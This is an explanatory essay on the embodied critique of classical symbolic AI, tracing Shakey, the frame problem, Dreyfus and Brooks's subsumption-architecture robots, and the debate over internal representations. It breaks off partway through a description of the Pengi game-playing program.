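# The embodied critique of classical AI: Brooks's robots, the symbol grounding problem and their bearing on language models

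## Classical AI and its early critics

Artificial intelligence took its name from a proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. For about thirty years afterwards, most researchers in the field built programs that store information as explicit symbols, such as a list of statements, and apply rules that turn some symbols into others. This approach is called classical or symbolic AI. From the mid-1980s, a loose group of roboticists, psychologists and philosophers argued that it was the wrong starting point because intelligence comes from dealing with a physical world through a body. Some of them added that a program which only manipulates symbols cannot mean anything by them. People now make the same criticism of language models, the networks behind present-day chatbots, because these models learn mostly from text. Whether it applies to them depends a good deal on what the original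 critics were objecting to.

### The symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University, two of the founders of classical AI, gave its clearest statement in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They define a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into larger structures called expressions. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system *interprets* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. Any general-purpose computer comes close to meeting this definition.

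The symbol system hypothesis is that such a machine has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Newell and Simon use "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. They use "sufficient" to mean that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. Either half could be false on its own. A big enough computer might be intelligent, for example, even if brains do not work by manipulating expressions. Newell and Simon present the hypothesis as an empirical claim, like the claim that all living things consist of cells, and say explicitly that it could be false.

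Their definition does require a link between an expression and the object it designates, so it is a little unfair to accuse them of ignoring the physical world. The problem was more with how the work was done. In much classical work, a person typed in the symbols and a person read the output, and the program had no physical contact with objects such as blocks or doors.

### Shakey

Shakey is the famous exception, a robot that a team at the Stanford Research Institute in California built and experimented with from 1966 to 1972. It was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera, a range-finder, whisker-like touch sensors, and a radio link to a large computer that ran most of the software. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's technical reports, which explain in detail how the robot worked.

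The system centred on a model of the robot's surroundings, written as statements in formal logic. One statement gave the robot's position in feet, for example, and another recorded that a certain door joined two certain rooms. The later experiments started with up to 170 statements. Vision routines added to the model, and a planning program, STRIPS, worked on the model alone. For each action the robot could take, STRIPS had a list of the conditions that must hold beforehand, the statements to delete from the model afterwards, and the statements to add.

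Suppose the robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, door 1 joins the rooms, and the goal is to have a box in room 1. The planning goes like this:

1. STRIPS tries to prove from the model that a box is in room 1, and fails.
2. It looks for an action whose added statements would complete the proof, and finds "push the box through a door into room 1".
3. That action requires the robot and the box to start in the same room. They do not, so "robot in room 2" becomes a new goal.
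4. "Go through door 1 into room 2" would achieve it, and the conditions for that action already hold. STRIPS deletes "robot in room 1" from a copy of the model and adds "robot in room 2".
5. In the altered model the push is possible. STRIPS applies it, proves the original goal, and outputs the plan: go through door 1, push the box back through door 1.

In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), a history of the field, Rodney Brooks uses the term "sense-model-plan-act" for designs in which a robot senses its surroundings, builds a model of them and plans its actions before it moves. He complains that the planner could ignore the actual world while it worked.

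That criticism is right about STRIPS but a bit unfair to Shakey as a whole. Another program, PLANEX, ran the plan and checked after each action which part of it still fitted the model. In one experiment, the team put an unexpected box in front of a door on the robot's route. The vision routines located the box and entered it in the model, and PLANEX switched to a route through another room by filling in the same general plan with different doors. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) explain in *Shakey* that the lower-level software repeatedly ran through tables of conditions and actions, each time carrying out the first action whose condition held. The robot also had motor reflexes that stopped it when a whisker touched something. So underneath the planner, Shakey had some of the quick coupling of sensing to movement that the critics would later ask for.

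Shakey was still very slow. According to Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, on a very good day it could make and execute a plan for moving blocks "over a period of hours". Brooks reports that in Shakey and the similar robots that followed it, perception and building the world model took up most of the processing time. A robot that needs so long to work out where things are can only operate where things stay put. The objects in Shakey's rooms mostly stayed put, though about once in a run of many hours somebody would secretly move a block.

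The fragility also came from the difficulty of building a reliable model from camera images. The team painted the blocks red, grey or white so that their edges would show, chose floor tiles without visible markings, ran dark moulding along the foot of the walls and lit the rooms to remove shadows. Even so, according to Nilsson's reports, the routine that checked for a clear path raised false alarms at the texture of the tiles, and shadows and reflections could still cause errors after a fix. Brooks wrote in 1991 that no mobile robot had yet done in an ordinary office everything Shakey did in its prepared rooms. He meant this as a criticism of Shakey's method, but his own robots had not done so either.

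A better test came in the early 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA paid for a vehicle to follow a paved road by camera. As Brooks tells it, the first attempts built a three-dimensional model of the road and planned a path along it, but the models were badly wrong. Two teams then dropped the model and wrote programs that found the region of the picture that looked like road and steered to keep the vehicle on it. This worked. The teams changed their method under pressure to get something running, while the task stayed the same, so the result is decent evidence that a full model can be a hindrance, though following a road is much simpler than fetching a box from another room.

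### The frame problem

Keeping a symbolic model up to date raised another difficulty, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules: painting an object blue makes it blue, and moving an object to the garden puts it in the garden. If object A is painted blue and then moved to the garden, anyone would say it is still blue. But this does not follow from the two rules, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

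One can add the missing statements by hand, such as that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. Logicians call these *frame axioms*. McCarthy notes in *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) that this is feasible for a few actions and properties. But the number of axioms needed grows roughly as the number of actions times the number of properties, so ten actions and a hundred properties need about a thousand axioms, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves a property unchanged.

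STRIPS got round this by assuming that whatever an action's description does not delete stays true. That assumption does not cover indirect effects. If the model contains "the robot is next to the box" and the robot drives off, that statement has to be deleted. Shakey's programmers had each action update a short list of basic facts, such as the robot's position, and recorded which of these facts every other statement depended on. When a program fetched a statement whose supporting facts were no longer in the model, the system deleted it. This works as long as a programmer has foreseen the dependencies.

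Logicians have since found compact ways to write "and nothing else changes". Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, warns that philosophers have stretched the name to cover objections to computational theories of mind that only superficially resemble the original problem. The most interesting of these objections is about relevance, or how a system that stores many facts could find the few that bear on what has just happened without going through them all. This is the version that mattered to the embodied critics, and better notation does not solve it. A robot has less need to deduce where the box is if it looks again.

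### Neural networks and language models

Some AI researchers built neural networks instead of writing rules. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal x by the weight w of its connection, adds up the results with a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed curve σ to give its output: y = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). To train the network, researchers give it an input, compare its output with the correct answer, and adjust the weights to reduce the error.

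In the late 1950s and 1960s researchers studied perceptrons, early networks in which only one layer of units could learn. A theorem guaranteed that a perceptron would learn any distinction for which suitable weights existed. But no such weights exist for many distinctions, such as "one or the other but not both". After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of such negative results in 1969, researchers did little work on these networks for about fifteen years. Adding layers removes the limitation but makes it unclear which weights caused a wrong answer. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution called backpropagation. It works backwards through the layers, calculates how much the error E would change with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, replacing w with w − η ∂E/∂w, where η is a small number that sets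 the step size.

Brooks was unimpressed by the new networks trained with backpropagation. They learned slowly and needed tuning by hand, which made them awkward for robots, and most worked on data that a researcher had prepared. So a network can do without explicit symbols and rules and still have no more contact with the world than a theorem-prover has.

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next piece, which may be a word or part of one. Training uses backpropagation on an enormous body of writing to adjust the network's weights so that they favour the pieces that actually follow. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and with rewards for good ones, and many current models also take images and operate software tools. In the basic training on text, whatever the model picks up about boxes and doors comes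 from what people have written about them, whereas Shakey's programmers typed in such facts themselves.

### Turing's choice, Grey Walter's tortoises and Dreyfus

Alan Turing considered giving a thinking machine a body before AI was a field, in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report that was not published until 1970. He suggested that one could imitate a whole person with television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers and so on, but that this would be a tremendous undertaking and the machine would still know nothing of food, sex or sport. He preferred to begin with a machine that had little or no body, and with work that needs little contact with the outside world, chiefly games and codebreaking. He also considered language learning, but it seemed to him to "depend rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible".

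The reasons were practical, and they remained valid for decades. In *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018), Brooks recalls that in the early 1960s a researcher who wanted a picture in a computer had to photograph the scene on film, make a print, fix it to a rotating drum and scan it with a single light sensor. Turing returned to the matter in 1950 and described two routes, one through abstract activities such as chess and the other through a machine with the best sense organs money could buy, which people would teach to understand and speak English. AI researchers took the chess route. Brooks thinks this began as a concession to the equipment and became a principle, though he grants that Turing was right "in principle" that a machine might pass for human in typed conversation without a body.

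William Grey Walter, a physiologist in Bristol who belonged to the same London dining club as Turing, took the opposite approach. From 1949 he built small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. Boden, in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, lists the parts: two valves, two relays, two motors, two condensers and a sensor, some of them taken from old alarm clocks. A few rules set how the motors responded to light. In the dark, the drive motor ran at half speed and the steering motor at full speed, so the tortoise wandered and scanned. In moderate light, the steering motor stopped and the tortoise drove ahead at full speed. In strong light, the steering motor restarted at half speed and turned it away. A touch on the shell made it back off. Because each tortoise carried a small lamp, two of them, or one and a mirror, would repeatedly approach, bump and retreat in a sort of dance that no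 one had explicitly programmed.

Most scientists took the tortoises for toys. Boden blames the newspaper publicity and Grey Walter's failure to write a full account of the theory. Brooks also blames a technical limit of cybernetics, Grey Walter's field, which studied feedback and control in animals and machines but had no way of breaking behaviour down into parts. Boden's evidence suggests that Grey Walter did have a way. In an unpublished manuscript of about 1961, he divided the act of getting round an obstacle to a lamp into four reflexes, some of which took priority over others. Boden considers this equivalent to the subsumption architecture, the layered control scheme that Brooks introduced in 1986.

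Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, raised a different objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who had put practical, bodily activity ahead of detached reasoning. Dreyfus thought classical AI assumed that a skilled person applies rules to facts, perhaps unconsciously. But the person must also tell whether a rule covers the situation at hand. That requires either another rule, which raises the same difficulty, or a grasp of the situation that is not itself a rule. People evidently don't go on consulting rules forever, and Dreyfus concluded that they eventually rely on a practised feel for what matters. He held that they have this feel because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life, and that no list of facts and rules would amount to it.

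Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart extended his critique in *Mind over Machine* (1986) with an account of how people acquire skills. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, but an experienced driver changes when the engine feels right and may be unable to name any speed. The brothers also had an international chess master, Julio Kaplan, play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out at about one a second, and Kaplan still more than held his own.

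With one player and no comparison group, this is closer to an anecdote than an experiment, though it does make it hard to believe that strong play depends on conscious calculation. Newell and Simon never claimed that it did. Their hypothesis concerns the mechanism, which can follow rules that the person is unaware of. The regress argument is stronger, but neural networks show its limit. The computer running a network follows exact rules of arithmetic at every step, and none of them is a rule about when to change gear. So Dreyfus had a case against writing skill down as explicit rules, but a much weaker one against computers. Brooks found Dreyfus's criticism of AI's attempts to write down everyday knowledge useful, but added in a footnote that he did not accept all of Dreyfus's arguments.

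### From 1986 to 1993

By Brooks's account, a number of people began around 1984 to worry that intelligence had to cope with a changing world at the pace of an animal. Their main publications, and those of philosophers and psychologists with related concerns, came close together:

- **1986.** Brooks publishes the subsumption architecture in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*.
- **1987.** Philip Agre and David Chapman describe Pengi, a program that plays a video game without making plans. Brooks circulates *Intelligence Without Representation* as a memo at MIT.
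- **1990.** The psychologist Stevan Harnad publishes *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, which asks how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks sets his physical grounding hypothesis against Newell and Simon's.
- **1991.** *Intelligence Without Representation* appears in a journal, and Brooks presents *Intelligence Without Reason* at the field's main international conference. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch publish *The Embodied Mind*, which carries the case from robots to human cognition.
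- **1993.** Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein announce a plan to build a humanoid robot, Cog. The same year Simon, writing with Alonso Vera, replies to the critics that Pengi and Brooks's robots are symbol systems too.

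## How Brooks's robots worked

The designers of Shakey and most later mobile robots divided the control program by function, with a separate part for each step of the sense-model-plan-act chain. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, points out that such a robot cannot do anything until every part exists, and that changing one part tends to force changes in its neighbours.

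Brooks cut the program by activity instead. Each part takes in sensor readings and produces a complete piece of behaviour, such as keeping clear of obstacles, and the parts run side by side. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, calls them "activity producers" and stresses that they deal with the world directly and not much with each other. In 1986 he planned eight levels of competence for a mobile robot, numbered from zero:

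- **Level 0.** Avoid contact with objects, whether they move or not.
- **Level 1.** Wander about without hitting anything.
- **Level 2.** Explore, by heading for distant places that look reachable.
- **Level 3.** Build a map and plan routes from one place to another.
- **Level 4.** Notice changes in surroundings that normally stay the same.
- **Level 5.** Reason about identifiable objects and do tasks that involve them.
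- **Level 6.** Make and carry out plans that change the world.
- **Level 7.** Reason about how objects behave and adjust plans to suit.

Brooks included planning and reasoning but put them at the top, partly because movement and perception had taken far longer to evolve. A robot with only level 0 is already a complete working robot, though it does little.

To show why the parts should run side by side, Brooks imagines a robot inspecting a railway track when a train comes. Getting off the track becomes much more important than finishing the inspection, but the robot must still keep its balance while it moves. In a layered design, the part that controls balance keeps working whatever the parts above it are doing.

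Brooks grants that some division by function remains inside each layer, since there are several steps between a sonar reading and a turn of the wheels. But he argues that each layer can have its own steps and needs only as much perception as its task requires, so nobody has to design one model of the world that serves every purpose.

### Machines, wires and messages

Brooks called his design the subsumption architecture. Each layer is a network of finite state machines, which are devices that are always in one of a fixed number of states and change state when a particular event occurs. A turnstile, for example, stays locked until someone pays, then stays unlocked until someone walks through.

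Brooks added registers, which hold values, and timers. In one state a machine may wait for a message or for a timer to run out. In another it may test its registers and branch to one of two further states, or calculate something from them and send out the result. Brooks found sixteen states more than enough for any machine he had written by 1986.

The machines send each other messages along wires, which the designer lays out in advance and which stay the same while the robot runs. A message that reaches a register overwrites the old contents, even if the machine has not used them yet. The sender gets no acknowledgement, and messages quite often go missing. This does little harm, because a new reading usually follows soon and is more use to a moving robot than a queue of old ones. The machines share no memory, and no central program decides which of them should act. (The parallel running was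 often simulated, though. Brooks's compiler turned the network into a conventional program with a scheduler that gave each machine its turn.)

A new layer influences an older one by tapping into its wires, in one of two ways:

- **Suppression.** A message on the new wire replaces whatever was travelling on the old one. The receiving machine treats it as if it had come from the usual source.
- **Inhibition.** A message on the new wire blocks the old one, and nothing takes its place.

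Suppression and inhibition both wear off quickly. In most of Brooks's robots, the clocks tick about every 0.04 seconds, a wire carries at most one message per tick, and each suppressing or inhibiting message holds for two ticks, or 0.08 seconds (Brooks 1990, *Elephants Don't Play Chess*). A higher layer that sends a message at every tick therefore keeps control without a gap. If it stops sending because it has finished or failed, the lower layer's messages get through again within 0.08 seconds, without anything having to detect the failure or hand control back.

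In the original version, the designer had to specify a longer period for each tap, so a single message could block a lower layer well after the reason for it had passed. Jonathan Connell, a doctoral student at MIT, introduced the short hold in later work.

A tap gives the higher layer precedence on only one wire, so the robot doesn't simply switch from one program to another. The lower layer keeps calculating, its other outputs still reach the motors, and the higher layer can read and build on the lower layer's intermediate results.

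### Allen

Allen, the first robot in the series, was about 43 centimetres across and 76 high, with a ring of twelve sonar range-finders and two cameras. It sent its readings by radio to a separate computer, which ran most of the program. Brooks describes three layers, corresponding to levels 0, 1 and 2.

The avoid layer has six machines. One cleans up the sonar readings and makes a rough map of the obstacles around the robot. Another treats each obstacle as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up these forces. If the total force is large enough, a third sends a command to move in the direction of that force. A fourth independently stops the robot when something is directly ahead, and the remaining two operate the motors.

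The wander layer adds only two machines. One picks a random heading about every ten seconds. The other adds that heading to the total push that the avoid layer has already calculated and sends the result to the motors, suppressing the avoid layer's own command.

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Take made-up units, with east and north as the positive directions, and put one obstacle 1 metre to the east and another 2 metres to the north:

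1. The eastern obstacle pushes west with a force of 1/1² = 1, which is (−1, 0).
2. The northern obstacle pushes south with a force of 1/2² = 0.25, which is (0, −0.25).
3. The total push is (−1, −0.25). With only the avoid layer running, the robot would move west and slightly south.
4. The wander layer happens to pick north-east, (0.5, 0.5).
5. The sum is (−0.5, 0.25), so the robot heads mostly west and a little north.

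The random heading has changed the robot's direction without steering it into either obstacle. If the eastern obstacle were only half a metre away, its push would be 4 and the sum would be (−3.5, 0.25), almost due west. The random heading has less influence as an obstacle gets closer, so the designer needs no separate rule about when safety comes first. The reflex that stops the robot keeps working because the wander layer does not interfere with its wire.

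The explore layer starts when the robot has been idle for a few seconds. It inhibits wandering to keep the robot still while it looks for a corridor of free space, then replaces the random heading with the corridor's. The robot still veers off course to avoid obstacles, so the layer measures the robot's actual movement from the wheels' rotation and sends corrected headings until it is near its goal. Brooks had intended to find corridors with the cameras, but that part was not ready, so a sonar routine took its place and usually picked the most distant point in the room.

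Allen spent a few hours moving around a laboratory and a computer room. With only the avoid layer running, it sat in an open space until someone approached, and then it moved away. Two people could herd it through a doorway or between rows of disk drives. It hit nothing, though Brooks admits that the people acting as moving obstacles took care to move slowly.

The forces can also cancel. When a sonar error led Allen to choose a goal on the far side of a wall, the robot drove towards the goal until its pull nearly equalled the push of the wall. In the units above, a pull of 0.5 balances the push of a wall about 1.4 metres away. The machine that adds the forces ignores very small results, so the robot stopped. The explore layer then detected that the robot was idle and started looking for another corridor. This is a decent way out of a dead end, but the design doesn't guarantee that the next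 corridor will be a better choice.

### Tom and Jerry, and Herbert

Tom and Jerry were two identical toy cars that showed how little computing the method needs. Brooks reports that each had four infrared sensors, three at the front and one at the rear, and that each sensor gave a single bit showing whether something was within a set distance. The whole program, with three layers, fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates and could run at a few hundred steps a second. The lower layers avoided obstacles and wandered, much as Allen's did, and the top layer drove towards anything that moved. Since the stopping reflex still worked, a car would chase its target but halt a little way short of it, although the program contained no instruction to follow at a distance.

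Herbert was much more ambitious. It wandered around the offices at MIT, looked for empty soft-drink cans on people's desks, and took them away. Connell, who programmed it for his doctorate, describes over forty behaviours running on 24 processors in *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (1989). Fifteen of the behaviours controlled the arm. Herbert had 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles and a laser system that measured distances up to about 3.7 metres across a 60-degree field and produced a 256-by-32-point image every second. The processors were slow 8-bit chips, and the links between them could carry at most ten short packets a second, but four processors in a chain could still spend about 30 instructions each on every point of the image.

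What makes Herbert unusual is that its behaviours sent one another no messages at all. Each took its input from sensors, and a fixed network settled which of them controlled the motors. They coordinated through the effects of their actions on the world:

1. The can-finder drives the robot until the arm is lined up with a can, and the wheels stop.
2. The arm behaviours read the wheel sensors. When these show that the body is no longer moving, the arm starts to search.
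3. Sensors on the hand locate the can, and the arm moves until the fingers are on either side of it.
4. The can breaks an infrared beam between the fingers, and the hand closes.
5. The closed hand sets off another behaviour, which pulls the arm back.

The can-finder never sends the arm a signal that there is a can. If a person put a can between Herbert's fingers, the robot would grasp it and retract its arm just as it would after a search. A program that followed a stored list of steps would have to handle that case separately. Brooks also says the arrangement lets the arm cope with many kinds of cluttered desk, but he gives no success rate, so it is hard to know how reliably Herbert collected cans. The arrangement also works only when the situation leaves a trace that a sensor can detect. It would not help a robot that had to remember which office it had already cleared, unless the robot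 left a mark there.

### Genghis

Genghis was a robot with six legs, 35 centimetres long and about a kilogram in weight. It carried four 8-bit processors with roughly 1 kilobyte of working memory and 10 kilobytes of program memory between them. Each leg had one motor to swing it forwards and backwards and another to lift and lower it. Brooks (1989), in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, built the controller in eight stages, each of which left a working robot. Adding up the machines he describes gives the following totals:

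| Stage | Machines added | Running total | What the robot gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 12 | 12 | Holds its legs in a standing position |
| Simple walking | 20 | 32 | Walks without sensing the ground |
| Force balancing | 12 | 44 | Eases off a leg that presses too hard |
| Leg lifting | 6 | 50 | Lifts a leg higher after it meets resistance |
| Whiskers | 2 | 52 | Raises the front legs before they hit an obstacle |
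| Pitch stabilisation | 2 | 54 | Sags less when it tips forwards or backwards |
| Prowling | 2 | 56 | Walks only when something warm moves nearby |
| Steered prowling | 1 | 57 | Turns towards the movement and follows it |

In simple walking, a single machine sends lift messages to the legs in a set order. When a leg gets one, it rises, which triggers another of that leg's machines to swing it forward. Meanwhile, a balancing machine adds up the swing positions of all six legs, counting forward as positive and backward as negative, and sends corrections that bring the sum back towards zero. If the raised leg swings 5 units forward, the five legs on the ground each swing about 1 unit back, which pushes the body forward. The raised leg's forward swing suppresses the correction to that leg. Another machine then lowers the leg, and the next leg rises.

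Brooks tried two orders for lifting the robot's six legs. In one, three legs lifted together every 1.2 seconds, as many insects do. In the other, a single leg lifted every 0.4 seconds, from back to front. Both gave a full cycle of 2.4 seconds, and Brooks could switch between them by replacing only the machine that sent the lift messages.

Brooks also took measurements on rough ground, though he rarely took any for his other robots. Genghis walked over a single obstacle 5 centimetres high while its tilt sensors took readings for 12 seconds. With simple walking, the standard deviation of the forward-and-backward tilt was 3.592 sensor units. Force balancing reduced it to 2.325, and pitch stabilisation to 1.921, a little over half the original figure. The standard deviation of the sideways tilt fell from 0.624 to 0.451 with force balancing and stayed about the same with pitch stabilisation. The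 test used only one obstacle, but the results support the claim that he could improve the robot by adding machines without changing the existing ones.

Brooks concluded that walking could emerge from simple reflexes with very little central control. This is true of the push that moves the body, which no machine directly commands. It is less true of the gait, because one central machine sets the order and timing of the steps, and the balancing machine is also central. Following people is perhaps a better example. The steering machine only shortens the backward swing of the legs on one side. This turns the robot so that it walks after a person, although the machines that run the legs receive no information about people.

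### Toto

All these robots responded mainly to what their sensors were picking up at the time, but the same method could also produce maps. Toto, which Maja Matarić programmed at MIT, built them using twelve sonars and a compass. Its lower layers made it follow walls and corridors without collisions. Other layers recognised types of landmark, such as a wall, a corridor or a cluttered area, from the pattern of sonar readings as the robot moved.

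The map was a collection of identical behaviours that initially did nothing. Brooks explains that whenever Toto found a new landmark, an unused behaviour became the node for that place and formed links with the nodes for neighbouring places. Each node was a small running program that became more active when the readings suggested that Toto was at that node's place, so the most active node showed where Toto was.

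A person chose a destination by pressing buttons on the robot, Toto. Activation then spread from that destination's node through the links to the rest of the map, and kept spreading as Toto moved. At each place, this local information was enough to direct Toto onwards, so no part of the program ever held a complete route.

The first version of Matarić's system could build a map and plan with it. She then added expectations about which landmark should come next, which let Toto recover after getting lost. Later she added a rough estimate of position from the compass, which helped Toto tell similar places apart. Toto thus reached level 3 of the 1986 plan. It is less clear whether its map counts as the kind of representation that Brooks rejected.

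### Building one layer at a time

Brooks was strictest about getting each layer working on a complete robot before starting the next. He tested the avoid layer thoroughly, then left it alone and added the wander layer on top. When the robot misbehaves after an addition, the new layer or its connections are the obvious place to look. If a higher layer doesn't send anything useful in time, the lower layers still produce sensible behaviour.

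He also insisted that the robots work in ordinary surroundings, with nothing built specially for them, unlike Shakey, which had painted blocks and carefully lit rooms. An earlier version of the 1986 paper (Brooks 1985) demonstrated the architecture only on a detailed simulation of the robot, but he deliberately made the simulation difficult. Its sonar beams could bounce off several walls, and every turn and forward movement could be wrong by up to 5 per cent. He warned that a cleaner simulation leads to control programs that are wrong for a real robot.

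People often asked Brooks whether such systems were nearly impossible to debug. He answered that they had given him little trouble, because anyone can see what a robot is doing wrong by watching it. Watching does seem enough to show that a robot is bumping into chairs, but with forty behaviours running at once, it may be much harder to see which one is responsible.

Another common objection was that a small change in its surroundings would make a robot fail. Brooks replied that researchers suffered from "puzzlitis", a habit of judging a system by the most obscure case it could solve. Handling such cases makes a program more complicated and can make it less reliable in ordinary use. He was willing to have his robots tested on problems that arise naturally. That standard is fair for an office robot, but it leaves much room for argument about which failures count, particularly when the published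 reports give so few failure rates.

### The problems Brooks left open

Allen in 1986 and Tom and Jerry in 1987 each had three layers, far fewer than the eight Brooks had planned. By 1990 the robots could do more, and Brooks listed the problems he thought his approach had to solve soon. One was how to make many behaviours ("more than a dozen") cooperate. Another was what to do when a task does require combining information from several sensors. He also had no automatic way of building the behaviours or the connections between them.

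Herbert had forty behaviours, far more than a dozen, but Connell had arranged them by hand for one task. Brooks lacked a general method for arranging behaviours. Twelve behaviours make 66 pairs in which one could in principle interfere with the other, and forty make 780. Most of these pairs will never compete for the same motor, but someone has to check them.

In one of the group's experiments, Ian Horswill and Brooks had a robot follow moving objects by camera, using two unreliable routines. One tracked a blob in the image and often lost it. The other detected motion and gave many false signals, especially when the robot itself was moving. The robot switched between them whenever one failed, and it managed to follow a black rubbish bin on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and a grey notebook dragged across a grey carpet. It did this without properly combining the two sources of information.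 Switching works when either source is good enough by itself for a moment, but Brooks counted the problem as unsolved when the answer depends on both at once.

Brooks was even franker in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, written at about the same time. He wrote that he did not know how well the method would scale, had no proof that it could do everything one might want, even in principle, and could not predict the conflicts that would arise when a designer combined behaviours. He also reported a major criticism of his original system, that its programming language gave no way to state which behaviour should take priority. The priorities existed only in the pattern of the wires, so a designer who wanted a robot to clean the floor but recharge when its battery was low had to work out which taps would produce that result.

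Leslie Kaelbling designed a language in which the programmer states the priorities explicitly, and Pattie Maes proposed a scheme in which behaviours become more or less active depending on circumstances. Maes and Brooks then had a six-legged robot learn to coordinate its behaviours. It received negative feedback when it fell down, and it learned to walk. This was a step away from wiring everything by hand, although the robot learned only when to use behaviours that people had already written.

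Brooks also suggested a way to prove that a single behaviour works. Following a wall, for example, could mean keeping the readings of three sonars within certain ranges. The designer would show that, in every situation that could produce readings within those ranges, the robot's next action keeps them there. The robot would not need a model of the wall or an estimate of its own uncertainty. Brooks offered this as a direction for research and did not carry out such a proof. A proof of this kind would cover only one behaviour at a time, so it would not rule out the conflicts between behaviours that he could not predict.

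Brooks did not think classical AI was better placed. He said classical researchers had shown sophisticated reasoning in very simple settings and hoped it would carry over to complicated ones, while he had shown simple behaviour in complicated settings and hoped it would carry over to sophisticated tasks. He found the two approaches somewhat complementary and thought it worth asking whether a combination would be more powerful, but he set that question aside.

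## Does intelligent behaviour need internal representations?

Brooks thought his robots showed something general about intelligence, and in *Intelligence Without Representation* he called representation "the wrong unit of abstraction" for the greater part of an intelligent system. A representation is an internal state that stands for something, such as the statement in Shakey's model that a certain door joins two rooms. Some critics replied that Brooks's robots already contained representations, and others that the robots would need them for anything harder. The dispute is partly about what counts as a representation, but it also raises a substantive question about which tasks a machine can do by looking and which it can do only by remembering or working things out.

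### Brooks's argument

Brooks starts by objecting that researchers in classical AI did the hard part of the problem themselves when they decided, before the program started, which features of a scene mattered. In a standard puzzle, a monkey has to reach some hanging bananas by climbing on a box. The program receives a description of the scene in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what, and only has to search through the possibilities that remain. Brooks points out that a program that had to tell whether the bananas were rotten would need a quite different description.

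Brooks's next premise is that a central model goes out of date. The Cart, a camera-guided robot at Stanford, built a model of its surroundings and used it to plan a path. It moved so slowly that the sun shifted during a run, and Brooks reports that the moving shadows disrupted its estimate of its own position and made it fail.

A robot can sense the world whenever it needs to know something, instead of consulting an internal model. Brooks's slogan was that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. His physical grounding hypothesis adds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and actuators, rather than typed input and output. Brooks says that in his group's experience, once designers commit themselves to this, the need for traditional symbolic representations "soon fades entirely".

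He adds that most of what people and animals do is routine activity among things they can perceive, and concludes that designers should not build most of an intelligent system out of representations.

The complaint about researchers is fair, but it counts only against descriptions that people write by hand, and a system might learn its own. The slogan that the world is its own best model is less true for a robot with a ring of sonars, which can consult only the part of the world that its sensors reach. As evidence, Brooks says that Allen performed better than the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation, but he gives no figures. Nobody had measured how much of human activity is routine in the sense the argument requires, either.

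### What Brooks rejected

Brooks rejected classical representations, in which symbols stand for individual objects and a general reasoning program can combine and rearrange them. He also rejected central models that the whole system consults and explicit representations of goals. People have also credited him with the broader claim that intelligent behaviour needs no representations at all, but he denied this. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, he called the criticism "invalid" and wrote, "There can, however, be representations which are partial models of the world".

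The earlier paper's title makes the misreading understandable. But Brooks didn't retreat on how far his method would go. When some colleagues suggested that he was exaggerating for effect and privately knew that robots would also need classical reasoning, he answered that the new approach could "cover the whole story", including human intelligence, and that experience would show whether he was right. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, concludes that Brooks's main distinction is his rejection of central control, and that his systems have "as much or as little representation as traditional AI".

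Herbert, the can-collecting robot, came closest to having no internal representations. According to Brooks, it stored no information for more than three seconds, yet it had to bring each can back to where it had started. Its navigation rules had the form "when going south through a door, turn left". It followed one set of rules when its fingers were apart and another when they were closed around a can, so the hand recorded whether the robot was on its way out or home. Onlookers thought Herbert was planning paths and building a map. It picked up cans over 100 times and navigated for many hours, but Brooks mentions only one run in which it completed the whole errand.

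### Pengi

Agre and Chapman's *Pengi* (1987) applied much the same idea to software. Their program, Pengi, plays the video game Pengo, whose rules Spector sets out in *Situated Activity*. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. Both the penguin and the bees can kick a block so that it slides, and a sliding block kills whatever it hits.

A conventional program would give every object a name, such as BEE-34, track its position and simulate possible moves. Pengi instead uses what *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre, 1988) calls *deictic representation*, which picks things out by their relation to the player and to what the player is doing, as in "the-bee-I-am-attacking". When Pengi switches its attack to another bee, the same circuitry applies, and the program never has to work out which bee it is.

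Pengi has a visual system, which keeps markers on a few places on the screen, and a central circuit, which stores nothing from one moment to the next. The circuit can ask the visual system, for example, to find the first object to the right of a marker. Pengi's best trick is to attack a bee that has no block in line with it:

1. The visual system finds a block which, if kicked, would slide along a clear path and stop against another block, in line with the bee.
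2. The penguin kicks it, and the block stops there.
3. Pengi now detects a block in line with a bee and a clear path between them.
4. The penguin moves behind the block and kicks it at the bee.

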